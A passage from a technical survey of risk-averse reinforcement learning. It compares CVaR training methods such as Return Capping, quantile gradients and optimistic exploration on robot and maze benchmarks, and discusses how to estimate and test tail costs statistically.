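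The method spreads the capped return over the steps of the episode. If the running total goes from A to B in one step and the cap is C, the adjusted reward is min(B, C) − min(A, C). With a cap of 10 and rewards of 6, 8 and −5, the running totals are 6, 14 and 9, and the adjusted rewards are 6, 4 and −1. Without discounting, this is the same per-step reward that Muni and colleagues derived from the shortfall. The policy's input includes the running total.

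#### Choosing the cap

Nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance, so the program moves the cap part of the way towards the current batch's VaR after each update. It also enforces a minimum cap, because otherwise the cap could settle on a tail barrier, where every capped return would be the same and the policy would have nothing to learn from. The CVaR of any known policy is a valid minimum, because it can't exceed the best CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's VaR. Mead and colleagues suggest setting the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

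Methods are compared by the number of environment steps. The main baseline applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to the worst fraction α of episodes. PPO is a common policy gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy.

| Task | α | Steps for Return Capping | Result against PPO on the worst episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game, six bets | 0.2 | 1,000,000 | Higher CVaR |
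| Road navigation | 0.05 | 400,000 | Similar, but two of the baseline's eight seeds failed |
| Maze, continuous positions | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | Best path in six of six seeds, against two of six |
| Maze, grid positions | 0.2 | 100,000 | Same path in about half the steps |
| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | 1,500,000 | Safe side without excessive caution |

Agents trained with the standard CVaR gradient did worse than this baseline on several tasks. They never reached the goal in the continuous maze and learned to bet nothing in the betting game.

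The choice of minimum cap had a large effect in both mazes. Setting it to the best policy's VaR, as the proof requires, produced the worst results in the mazes but the best in the betting game. Mead and colleagues think that a high cap drives the policy to the short path before it has discovered the long one. With a low cap, path length doesn't matter at first, so the policy can explore. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing minimum did not work consistently, and the method needed the CVaR of an ordinary policy that took 400,000 steps to train. A researcher with a small compute budget may not be able to run that much training.

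### Weighting each step by its chance of ending in the tail

Two episodes can be identical for 300 steps before one crashes and the other ends safely. The standard CVaR gradient uses only the one that crashes, even though the first 300 steps of both are equally informative. Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, instead weight each step's cost by the probability, judged just after that step, that the episode will end in the tail.

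Let c_t be the cost of step t and Q_t the probability that the total cost C will reach VaR, given everything up to and including that step. If no ties occur at VaR, then

α × CVaR = E[Σ Q_t c_t].

This is because the left side equals the average of C over all episodes, with C counted only when the episode is in the tail. For each step, the program can replace that yes-or-no outcome with its predicted probability. This leaves the average unchanged and removes the noise from events after the step.

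For a policy that observes only the state, Q_t depends only on the next state and on how far the running total is from VaR. A second model learns to predict Q_t from complete episodes, with every step providing a training example. An ordinary policy gradient can then use the weighted costs in place of the original ones.

Kim and Min tested the method on a card game in which the player draws numbers between 0 and 4 and takes a penalty of about 30 if the total passes 21. The policy has a single weight, the total at which it tends to stop. The best value is about 16.4 for the mean and 14.2 for CVaR at α = 0.1. At the CVaR optimum, the variance of the gradient estimate was 6.7 with predicted weights and 24.7 for the standard gradient. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of episodes, so the standard gradient would need nearly four times as many episodes to match it. A version that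 tracked VaR but did not predict tail membership had a variance of 24.0, so almost all of the improvement came from the predictions.

With the same batch size of 16 and the same learning rate, the predictive method also reached 14.2 sooner, but it began with a prediction model already fitted to the starting policy, and the learning curves don't count the episodes needed for that fit. The update has correction terms for the way VaR and the predictions shift as the policy changes. Kim and Min give these terms fixed multipliers rather than solving for the exact ones, so the lower variance may come with some bias, though the method still found the right answer in this game.

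When many episodes have the same cost, the weighted sum can differ from α × CVaR. In the maze where 90% of episodes cost exactly 32, α × CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1.6, but the weighted sum is 0.9 × 32 = 28.8 because it counts every failure. This could help in principle, since the weighted sum falls as failures become rarer while CVaR doesn't change. But when Luo and Delage tested the method with neural networks in a similar maze, it failed, earning some reward at first and then losing it. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning a prediction that depends on the running total.

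### Gradients from tail quantiles

Luo and Delage add quantile gradients to the CVaR gradient. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because CVaR is the average of the tail quantiles. The addition helps because a single quantile, unlike CVaR, can be decomposed step by step, so a critic can learn from every step.

The critic predicts ten quantiles of the future return from each state. For each episode, the program does the following.

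1. Choose a starting level between 0 and α, and look up the return that the critic predicts at that level. This is the target.
2. After each reward, subtract the reward from the target. In the new state, find the lowest level whose predicted return reaches what remains. Bad luck raises the level and good luck lowers it.
3. Score each action by its current level minus the share of predicted outcomes that fall short of the target.

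If the current level is 0.05, an action scores +0.05 when none of its predicted outcomes fall short and −0.25 when 30% do. The policy can learn from successful episodes as well as failed ones, because both supply scores. The scores depend on the running total during training, but the finished policy observes only the state.

The approximation is coarse. With ten evenly spaced levels, the lowest two are 0.05 and 0.15, so at α = 0.1 every starting level rounds to 0.05 and the tail average becomes a single quantile. It is also unknown whether the updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary start, so the case for the method is mainly experimental.

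### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

A careful driver on an empty road does much the same as any other driver. Luo and colleagues build on this observation with a policy of the form

π = w × π′ + (1 − w) × π_neutral,

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, depends on the state. Every episode helps to train the risk-neutral part, through an offline algorithm that learns from stored data. The CVaR gradient trains only w and the adjustable part π′. Because the risk-neutral part already reaches the goal in many episodes, the worst returns vary and the CVaR gradient is less likely to vanish.

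A maze suits this method especially well because the safe path differs from the short one mainly at the first square. After training, w was high only around the start. With 50 episodes per update at α = 0.1, the method learned the safe path, while the standard CVaR gradient failed to. But Luo and colleagues gave the method the best risk-neutral policy in advance, so the learning curve leaves out the training needed to find it.

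In the harder tasks, the risk-neutral part of the mixture was learned alongside the rest. Simulated two-legged and four-legged robots earned reward for moving away from their starting point in either direction, with large random rewards on one side. At α = 0.2 and 15 episodes per update, robots trained with the mixture learned to move away from the noisy side, while those trained with the standard gradient, which had at most two useful episodes per update, stayed near the start.

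Training the risk-neutral part first and then freezing it produced a poor risk-averse policy in Lunar Lander. Luo and colleagues froze that part after 3,000 episodes of ordinary training, then trained the rest. They suspect the frozen network had seen too few states along the safer route to choose good actions there.

The mixture also does badly when safe and risk-neutral behaviour conflict. Mead and colleagues modified Lunar Lander so that landing on the noisy side added 70 points on average. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy, while Return Capping learned to land on the other side.

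### Fitting a curve to the tail

With 200 episodes and α = 0.005, the tail contains one episode. Peaks-over-threshold methods estimate the tail's average cost from a larger group of bad episodes. They choose a threshold u that perhaps 10% of episode costs exceed, fit a curve to the amounts above u, and use the curve to extrapolate to the far tail.

For many distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which

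Pr(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. At ξ = 0 the curve is exponential, positive values make extreme costs more likely, and negative values imply a maximum possible cost. If m is the mean excess and v its variance, matching both gives

ξ = ½(1 − m²/v) and σ = ½m(1 + m²/v).

Write p for the share of episodes above u, and let s = p/α. As long as α is smaller than p and ξ is below 1,

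CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

When α equals p, s is 1 and the formula reduces to the threshold plus the mean excess. At ξ = 0, the full formula becomes u + σ(1 + log s).

Suppose 20 of 200 episodes cost more than 50, with a mean excess of 10 and a variance of 125. Then ξ = 0.1, σ = 9 and s = 0.1/0.005 = 20, and the estimated CVaR is about 95. With one episode in the tail, the standard estimator would give a zero gradient. The fitted estimate depends on all 20 large costs, so each can affect the update.

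The estimate also depends heavily on the spread of those 20 costs. With the same mean excess, a standard deviation of 10 gives a CVaR of 90, and one of 15.8 gives 109. One or two large losses could make that difference. The moment formula always gives a ξ below ½, so it understates the heaviest tails. If every failure has the same cost, the variance is zero and the formula cannot fit a curve, so the method does not work at a tail barrier. A curve fitted to ordinary losses also cannot predict a separate kind of disaster that has not yet occurred.

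An earlier algorithm by Davar and colleagues, the peaks-over-threshold policy gradient, changes one policy weight at a time and recomputes the estimated CVaR after each change. This is practical for a policy with a few weights. A modest network with 8 inputs, 4 outputs and two layers of 128 units has 18,180 weights, so one gradient would take 18,181 evaluations.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* avoids this problem by differentiating the CVaR formula directly, which gives the gradient for all the weights at once. The program tests how well the Pareto curve fits at each candidate threshold, holds the chosen threshold fixed during the update, and uses ordinary empirical CVaR if no threshold passes. Passing is weak evidence of a good fit when few costs exceed the threshold, because the test rarely rejects any curve on a small sample.

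The new method requires each episode's cost to change smoothly with the policy's weights. This holds in its main application, where a network trades to offset the risk of a financial contract and a formula gives the loss from the trades, but not in a simulator that counts collisions. In the trading task, the fitted and empirical versions performed similarly in normal markets, but the fitted version had lower losses in extreme scenarios at every training sample size tested. This is encouraging for short training on smooth financial losses, but it is little evidence about tasks such as keeping a robot from falling.

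### Learning speed at equal numbers of episodes

Luo and Delage compare these methods most directly. They run each method with ten seeds per task. Each method updates its policy after 20 new episodes, although the mixture's risk-neutral part also reuses old ones. Their learning curves support the following ranking.

| Method | Maze (α = 0.1) | Lunar Lander (α = 0.2) | Inverted pendulum (α = 0.2) |
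|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Fails | Slow | Slow, but avoids the noisy region |
| Predictive weights | Improves, then fails | Fails | High return, often in the noisy region |
| Return Capping | High return, safe path in some seeds | Fast, less often on the safe side | High return, often in the noisy region |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than standard | Faster than standard, slower than the rest |
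| Quantile gradients | Fast, safe path | Fast, nearly always on the safe side | High return, avoids the noisy region |

Quantile gradients perform best in all three tasks, but the maze result is probably unfair to Return Capping. Luo and Delage fixed its cap at the best policy's VaR, the setting that Mead and colleagues had found to work worst in mazes. In the other two tasks, the noisy rewards average zero, so avoiding them doesn't lower the mean return. These two tasks therefore test whether a method responds to risk, but not whether it trades average reward for lower risk.

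CeSoR was not in that comparison because it needs control of the simulator, but Luo and colleagues tested it against their mixture in the car-following task, with α = 0.05 and 80 episodes per update. CeSoR learned fastest and finished with the best CVaR, the mixture was slightly behind, and the standard gradient was worst. Adding CeSoR's schedule to the mixture sped up early learning without changing the final mean return. CeSoR is therefore a strong candidate when episodes are scarce and the researcher can vary the simulator's conditions, provided the batch is large enough to estimate its quantile.

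Most of these experiments are much longer than Silva's 200 episodes. Return Capping's grid maze used the same 100,000 steps as one of Silva's runs, but its episodes last at most 100 steps, so training included at least 1,000 episodes. At 20 episodes per update, a run of 200 episodes allows only ten updates, and a critic or prediction model trained from scratch has to become useful within that time.

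Kim and Min's trading experiment comes closer to short training. Each episode is one day of trading in a pair of stocks. After initial training on 330 days of data, the program retrained the policy every other day on the previous ten days. The predictive method earned the highest cumulative return over the remaining 660 days, ahead of the standard CVaR gradient and ordinary training. But the objective weighted the mean ten times as heavily as CVaR, and Kim and Min report the cumulative return rather than the average of the worst days. The policy may therefore have earned more without losing any less on its worst days.

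## Tails that the tested policies cannot control

The methods of the previous section assume that a policy with a better tail exists and that training has trouble finding it. On some tasks no such policy may exist, or it may earn so little reward that nobody would use it. Longer training or a less noisy gradient would not help there. Tetteh and Fleming looked for such tasks by training many kinds of safe policy on simulated robots and measuring each one's return and tail cost.

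The budget is still 25 per episode, and a policy is tail-safe if its CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 25. Each result comes from 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, usually after a million steps of training.

### Five standard methods on three navigation tasks

In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal or press the right button in an arena with hazards, and the layout changes every episode. Tetteh and Fleming began with five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost. The three with "Lagrangian" in their names penalize cost by an adjustable amount, while the other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the limit into each policy update. Each row averages one to four training runs.

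| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
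| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but every algorithm except CPO also exceeded the mean budget it was trained to meet. Their bad tails are therefore weak evidence that a mean constraint fails to control the tail, since these policies may have needed more training or a heavier penalty. CPO is the only policy here that is safe on average and unsafe in the tail, and it barely performs the task. Its ten worst episodes account for about 14 of its mean cost of 19.

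### Tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 single-seed training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

- Feasibility gating (13 runs): a critic predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In the strictest version, the policy pursues reward where it can and only safety where it can't.
- Budget as state (4 runs): the policy observes what fraction of the episode's budget remains, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget has run out. This is close to the running-total method.
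- Tail-driven penalty (12 runs): the critic still predicts mean cost, but the penalty weight depends on the tail of the ten most recent training episodes.
- Quantile critic (9 runs): a distributional critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and the policy pays a penalty for the worst of them in each state.

All four methods failed in the same way. As the constraint tightened on PointGoal1, the return approached zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The methods with a penalty weight kept a high return only when that weight was near zero, and their mean cost was then far over budget. On PointButton1, the two penalty methods had returns near zero and CVaR between 200 and 420 at every setting.

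A robot that gives up on its task can still have a terrible tail, probably because cost accrues on every step spent in a hazard. If the robot drifts into one and has no incentive to leave, it can accumulate a cost in the hundreds. In Tetteh and Fleming's recordings of another method, the highest-cost navigation episodes did accumulate violations over much of their length. They suggest that return falls because hazards lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing danger also discourages progress.

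A poor CVaR estimate is unlikely to explain the whole failure, because two of the four families don't use one. It could still explain the failure in the other two. In the tail-driven family, the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so a penalty based on CVaR depends on one episode at a time. No training run lasted more than a million steps, so the effect of training for several million remains an open question.

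### Locomotion and the part played by CVaR

Locomotion tasks, where robots earn reward for running but must keep to a speed limit, gave the opposite result. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, which they built mostly from existing parts. It penalizes the worst quarter of the predicted cost distribution, and while collecting data it favours actions whose results are uncertain but could be good. They compared it with two of the standard methods and with WCSAC, which constrains CVaR by assuming that costs follow a normal curve. Each cell gives the mean return, then the CVaR of cost at α = 0.1.

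| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five seeds of Walker2d. On four navigation tasks it was never tail-safe, with CVaR between 204 and 468 and a return below 5. The severity of a tail under an ordinary method is a poor predictor of how hard it is to fix. SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR of 597 on HalfCheetah was worse than any of its navigation results, yet other methods reduced CVaR on HalfCheetah to zero.

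The CVaR penalty may not explain why OQ-SAC was tail-safe. Tetteh and Fleming also trained a variant that penalizes only the mean of the predicted cost, and it was tail-safe on every seed of HalfCheetah and Hopper. So was a variant that kept the CVaR penalty but dropped the optimistic exploration. On Hopper, the two variants returned 1,246 and 1,162 on average, against 877 for the full method, though the spread across three seeds is larger than these differences. Even SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah, with a return of 1,693, when they trained it towards a mean cost of 10 instead of 25, but this result comes from one seed.

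A bound in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) helps explain this. If costs are never negative, the worst fraction α of episodes can't contribute more than the whole mean, so CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. At α = 0.1, any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less has a CVaR of 25 or less. OQ-SAC's mean cost was between 0 and 2.4 on the four locomotion tasks. The robots had learned to stay under the speed limit almost all the time, which makes the tail safe whichever measure the penalty uses.

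So the task mattered more than the choice between mean and CVaR. CVaR was not the reason the locomotion tails were safe, nor was it the main cause of failure in navigation, where methods without it also failed. Comparing the variants does not isolate the effect of the penalty weight, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed the weight separately for each task and kept it in every variant.

### Episodes that are both safe and high-return

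Tetteh and Fleming propose judging whether a tail is controllable by whether the policy often produces episodes that are within budget and also earn a high return. They ran 200 episodes of each OQ-SAC policy they examined. On HalfCheetah, every episode was within budget, and the median return was 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% of episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,962. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some episodes within budget earned a high return, but these made up only 7% of the total.

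Part of this follows from the definitions. If the ten costliest of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, no more than nine of them can exceed 25, so a tail-safe policy has at least 91 episodes within budget. Those episodes also supply nearly all of its return. Measured on a finished policy, the sign therefore largely restates that the policy succeeded. It would be more useful for predicting success from an ordinary policy, before anyone spends compute on safety training, but nobody has tested it that way on these tasks.

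Frequent safe episodes are also not enough. Tetteh and Fleming found this when they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, which has eight as standard. They trained one OQ-SAC policy for each number and kept everything else the same.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | CVaR of cost (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
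| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

With two hazards, 94 episodes were within budget, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce that CVaR. This policy also failed to learn the task, which may be due to chance because it was trained with only one seed. If we exclude it, the tail gets steadily worse as the number of hazards increases, while the return does not drop much until there are sixteen.

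This fits the idea that safety and high return are harder to achieve together in crowded arenas, but the test is weak. It used one seed, and no setting was tail-safe, so it did not show a controllable tail becoming uncontrollable. The penalty weight was also fixed at 0.06, so 100 units of cost offset only about 6 units of reward, and a heavier penalty might have achieved more in each arena. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were already safe at full return, and a somewhat heavier penalty might have been enough to make the tail safe.

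Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge a larger problem, which is that their data can't separate task type from cost structure, because every tail that a method controlled was in locomotion and all the others were in navigation. An experiment by Tangri and Calliess separates them a little. Their EcoAnt task is locomotion, but the cost is the energy that the robot's motors use, and the constraint allows at most 2% of episodes to exceed a cost of 150. An unconstrained policy had a return of 1,321 and exceeded 150 in 69% of episodes. The one method that met the constraint on average, their own Canary, had a return of 81. Three other constrained methods exceeded 150 in 3% to 5% of episodes and still lost more than four fifths of the unconstrained return. A robot under a speed limit can still run just below it, but running at any speed uses energy. The result supports Tetteh and Fleming's explanation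 over a split between locomotion and navigation, though a looser energy limit might have preserved more of the return.

### Inactivity as false safety

A robot can stay under a speed limit by standing still. In the locomotion table, WCSAC has a CVaR of 4.5 on Ant, lower than SAC-Lagrangian's 6.1, so it would rank higher on tail cost alone. But its return is −683, compared with 2,909 for SAC-Lagrangian. WCSAC failed to perform the task, so its low cost isn't evidence of skill at avoiding harm.

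Three other studies found that pressure to reduce cost can produce this behaviour.

- In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), CPO had fewer failures as the cost limit fell, until at a limit of 0.01 the agent stopped moving. The paper attributes this to heavy penalties early in training, which the agent never gets over.
- In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents must reach a target at minimal cost. When the learning signal for reaching it was too weak, they stayed nearly still, at minimal cost. Methods with CVaR constraints were also too conservative on these tasks, and methods that constrain the mean did much better.
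- *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, reports a milder form. PPO-Lagrangian kept to each cost limit, but tighter limits gave lower rewards.

A policy can also become inactive late in training. In one run on Ant, Tetteh and Fleming let the penalty weight react to recent costs. The training return was 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but the final policy had a return of −628 and a tail-safe CVaR of 6.1. The final cost alone would make this run look successful.

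In navigation, even an inactive policy can have a dangerous tail. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of zero, a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. At α = 0.1, CVaR can be at most ten times the mean cost, so almost all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

For these reasons Tetteh and Fleming count a tail as controlled only if the policy keeps a comparable return. They set no fixed limit on how much return a safer policy may lose, so some cases are a matter of judgement. OQ-SAC's return on Hopper is a quarter lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, and a strict reader might not call that comparable. The variant that penalizes mean cost shows that the tail on Hopper can be controlled without losing return, because it is tail-safe and has a higher return than SAC-Lagrangian.

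### ORAC and optimistic exploration

An agent that avoids everything that might be dangerous never learns which of those things are safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with ORAC, which extends WCSAC and is the source of OQ-SAC's exploration rule. ORAC uses one policy to gather experience and another to act after training. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) introduced this idea for tasks without a cost constraint.

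1. Several critics predict reward and several predict the distribution of cost. Where they disagree, the agent has probably had little experience.
2. The optimistic reward is the critics' average plus a multiple of their spread. The optimistic tail cost is the average minus a multiple of the spread.
3. The weight on cost is the learned penalty weight, reduced by the amount by which the optimistic tail cost is under the limit, or increased by the amount by which it is over.
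4. The exploring policy shifts its action towards a higher optimistic reward minus weighted cost. A cap limits the size of the shift.

Suppose two critics predict rewards of 10 and 14 for an action, and two others predict tail costs of 6 and 10. The averages are 12 and 8, with a spread of 2 in each case. With a penalty weight of 3, the ordinary score is 12 − 3 × 8 = −12, which discourages the action. In their maze, McCarthy and colleagues add 3 times the spread to the reward and subtract 2 times the spread from the cost, which here gives optimistic values of 18 and 4. If the cost limit is 5, the weight falls to 2 and the score becomes 18 − 2 × 4 = 10. The agent is now more likely to try the action and observe its actual cost. The policy it will use after training still learns from the cautious estimate.

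The maze is a version of the Guarded Maze with separate costs. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long path always costs 4. The limit is 5 at α = 0.05. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten seeds for each method.

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC: seeds that learned the long path | ORAC: seeds that learned the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

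The failed WCSAC runs that McCarthy and colleagues describe took neither path, as did the standard CVaR gradient in the original maze. They report that with the more frequent guard, ORAC needed 230,000 steps on average and WCSAC needed 308,000, but they count each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's successful runs averaged about 180,000 steps, so in that setting optimism made success more reliable but not faster. All the agents also received a small bonus for visiting a corner on the long path.

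Optimism recovered less of the lost return in CityLearn, a simulation of a building that must keep its temperature steady through power cuts. An agent that limited only mean cost had a return of −606 and a CVaR of 861 at α = 0.05, over the limit of 720. WCSAC and ORAC both met the limit, with returns of −1,418 and −1,299. ORAC thus recovered about 15% of the return that WCSAC lost relative to the first agent. Most of that loss may be unavoidable when keeping the tail safe on this task, with too little exploration explaining at most part of it.

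### Whether longer training would help in navigation

McCarthy and colleagues also trained on PointGoal1, and their results are the best evidence that its tail can improve. They trained for five million steps with a cost limit of 10 and ten seeds. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1 and an average cost of 31.0 in its worst quarter of episodes. ORAC reduced that cost to 10.0 with a return of 32.8. WCSAC nearly matched it, with a cost of 10.6 and a return of 32.1, so ORAC's optimism explains little of the improvement.

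A better CVaR estimator may deserve more credit. McCarthy and colleagues replaced WCSAC's average of predicted quantiles with a version of the threshold formula. In a comparison over five seeds at α = 0.5, this lowered the CVaR of cost from 14.3 to 9.0, while the return fell only from 34.9 to 33.9.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Tetteh and Fleming. McCarthy and colleagues cut episodes to 400 steps and made each step cover more simulated time, so a robot crossing a hazard probably spends fewer steps in it and incurs less cost. They also averaged over the worst quarter of episodes. The average cost over the worst tenth could be up to 2.5 times as high, or 25 if the worst quarter averaged the limit of 10.

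Other results on PointGoal1 are less encouraging, because the methods that limited the tail had much lower returns. Tangri and Calliess rebuilt the task and trained 30 seeds for two million steps, allowing at most 2% of episodes to have a cost above 100. Canary and a method with a CVaR constraint each met this limit on 87% of seeds, but their returns were 4.0 and 6.4, compared with 69 without a constraint. On the benchmark's own version, Keswani and colleagues report a mean cost of 3.2 for WCSAC, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 was at most 32. Tetteh and Fleming's runs stalled at 130, so a much better tail is possible. But WCSAC's return was 5.5, compared with 22.8 for a method that slightly exceeded the mean-cost budget.

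Policies can therefore come close to a safe tail on PointGoal1, but studies disagree about how much return they lose by doing so. The one study that found a small loss differs from Tetteh and Fleming's in training length, episode length, simulation speed, tail fraction and the estimate of CVaR. Any of these could explain the different result. The most direct way to test the effect of training length would be to train on the unaltered task for five million steps.

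## How to test a claim about worst episodes

If researchers trained each policy for five million steps on PointGoal1 but evaluated it on only 100 episodes, the results would be weak evidence about its worst episodes. At α = 0.1, the tail would contain ten episodes, and another 100 episodes from the same policy could give a quite different CVaR. A second training run of the same method could also give a quite different CVaR.

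### The sampling error of an estimated CVaR

Call the amount by which a tail episode's cost exceeds VaR its excess, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the excess. For a large number n of evaluation episodes,

variance of the estimated CVaR ≈ [s² + (1 − α)m²]/(αn).

Manistre and Hancock (2005) derived this formula for insurers in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*. The s² term is the ordinary variance of an average over αn episodes. The m² term arises because VaR is estimated from the same sample, as Manistre and Hancock (2008) explain in a summary of the paper. At α = 1, the tail includes every episode, so there is no cutoff to estimate and the m² term disappears.

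The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it is roughly how far a typical estimate is from the true value. If the excess follows an exponential distribution, s equals m and the standard error is m × √((2 − α)/(αn)).

| Evaluation episodes | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44m | 0.62m | 1.4m |
| 1,000 | 0.14m | 0.20m | 0.45m |
| 10,000 | 0.04m | 0.06m | 0.14m |

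With 100 episodes and α = 0.01, the estimate is the worst cost in the sample, so there is no reason to trust a large-sample formula. The formula is still close if all costs follow an exponential distribution, in which case the exact figure is 1.3m.

A comparison of two policies includes the estimation error of both. With 100 episodes per policy, α = 0.1 and similar tails, the true difference in CVaR must be about 1.7 times the average amount by which tail episodes exceed VaR for a test at the usual 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If that average is 50, the difference must be about 86, which is more than three times the budget in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments.

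Pass or fail results are also unreliable when the CVaR is close to the limit. One of OQ-SAC's five seeds on Walker2d failed with a CVaR of 28.3 against a limit of 25. Even if the mean excess were only 10, the standard error of that CVaR would be 4.4, so the same policy might well have passed on a fresh 100 episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming use the same random seed for the i-th evaluation episode of every policy, so all policies on a task start from the same 100 situations. This makes comparisons less noisy, since an unusually hard layout raises the cost of every policy. It doesn't show how the policies handle a hazard that none of the 100 layouts contains.

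### Samples make the tail look too good

The estimated CVaR of cost is too low on average because it is the minimum, over all thresholds, of F in the threshold formula, computed from the sample. At the true VaR, the sample's F is a plain mean, so on average it equals the true CVaR. The minimum can't be higher than the sample's F at the true VaR, but it can be lower.

Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, reach the same conclusion by a different method and measure the bias in simulations of three kinds of financial loss. At α = 0.05 with 200 losses per sample, the estimates were 1.3% to 2.7% too low on average, and their standard deviation was 13% to 18% of the true value. With 1,000 losses, the bias was about 0.5% or less and the standard deviation was 6% to 8%. So the bias is usually small compared with the noise.

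The bias is larger for the earlier policy, whose episodes are 90% harmless and 10% harmful and whose true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. A sample of 100 episodes with seven harmful ones gives an estimate of 70, while a sample with thirteen still gives 100, because the tail holds only ten episodes. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and it averages about 88.

The bias is larger in smaller samples, so evaluating a new method on 50 episodes and the baseline on 1,000 gives the new method an unfair advantage. For returns, the estimated CVaR is too high instead of too low, which also makes the policy look better than it is. Kim and Hardy's correction can remove most of the bias, but it adds noise and sometimes makes the total error slightly larger. *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* (2009) proves that no estimator can be unbiased without assumptions about the shape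 of the distribution. It is simpler to evaluate every policy on the same number of episodes.

### Limits that hold for any distribution

The standard error depends on m and s, which ten tail episodes measure badly. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) avoid both with an upper limit on the CVaR of cost that needs only a known maximum cost b. With 95% confidence, the true share of episodes above any given cost is at most

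ε = √(ln 20/(2n))

higher than the share in the sample. The limit assumes the worst about this margin: it places a share ε of episodes at the maximum cost b, and fills the rest of the tail with the worst episodes observed.

With 100 episodes, ε is 0.12, which is larger than the whole tail at α = 0.1. The limit therefore equals b, which is 1,000 in Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, even if every observed cost was zero. A limit below b requires more than 150 episodes at α = 0.1 and about 15,000 at α = 0.01.

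The original paper mistakenly described this limit as independent of b. Thomas (2020) corrects this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The limit depends on the largest possible cost but not on the smallest. An older limit by Brown widens more slowly as α shrinks, in proportion to 1/√α instead of 1/α, but it requires costs to have a minimum, a maximum and a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply to costs that are counts.

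*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) generalizes the approach of Thomas and Learned-Miller by using the CVaR of a simpler distribution to bound the CVaR of the one under study. If costs have no maximum, a bound requires some other assumption. For heavy tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a bounded moment, which restricts how often extreme costs can occur. Such bounds are worth computing to guarantee something about one policy, but they are usually too wide for comparing two training methods.

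### Where the bootstrap is weak

The bootstrap gives narrower error bars without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. The program draws n episodes at random from the evaluation sample, allowing repeats, and computes their CVaR. It does this perhaps a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A bootstrap resample cannot contain an episode worse than the worst one in the original sample. Suppose a policy causes an accident in 1% of episodes and has no cost otherwise. A sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no accident, in which case the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. Kim and Hardy warn that resampling cannot remove the sampling error in the original data, especially in a tail where events are rare.

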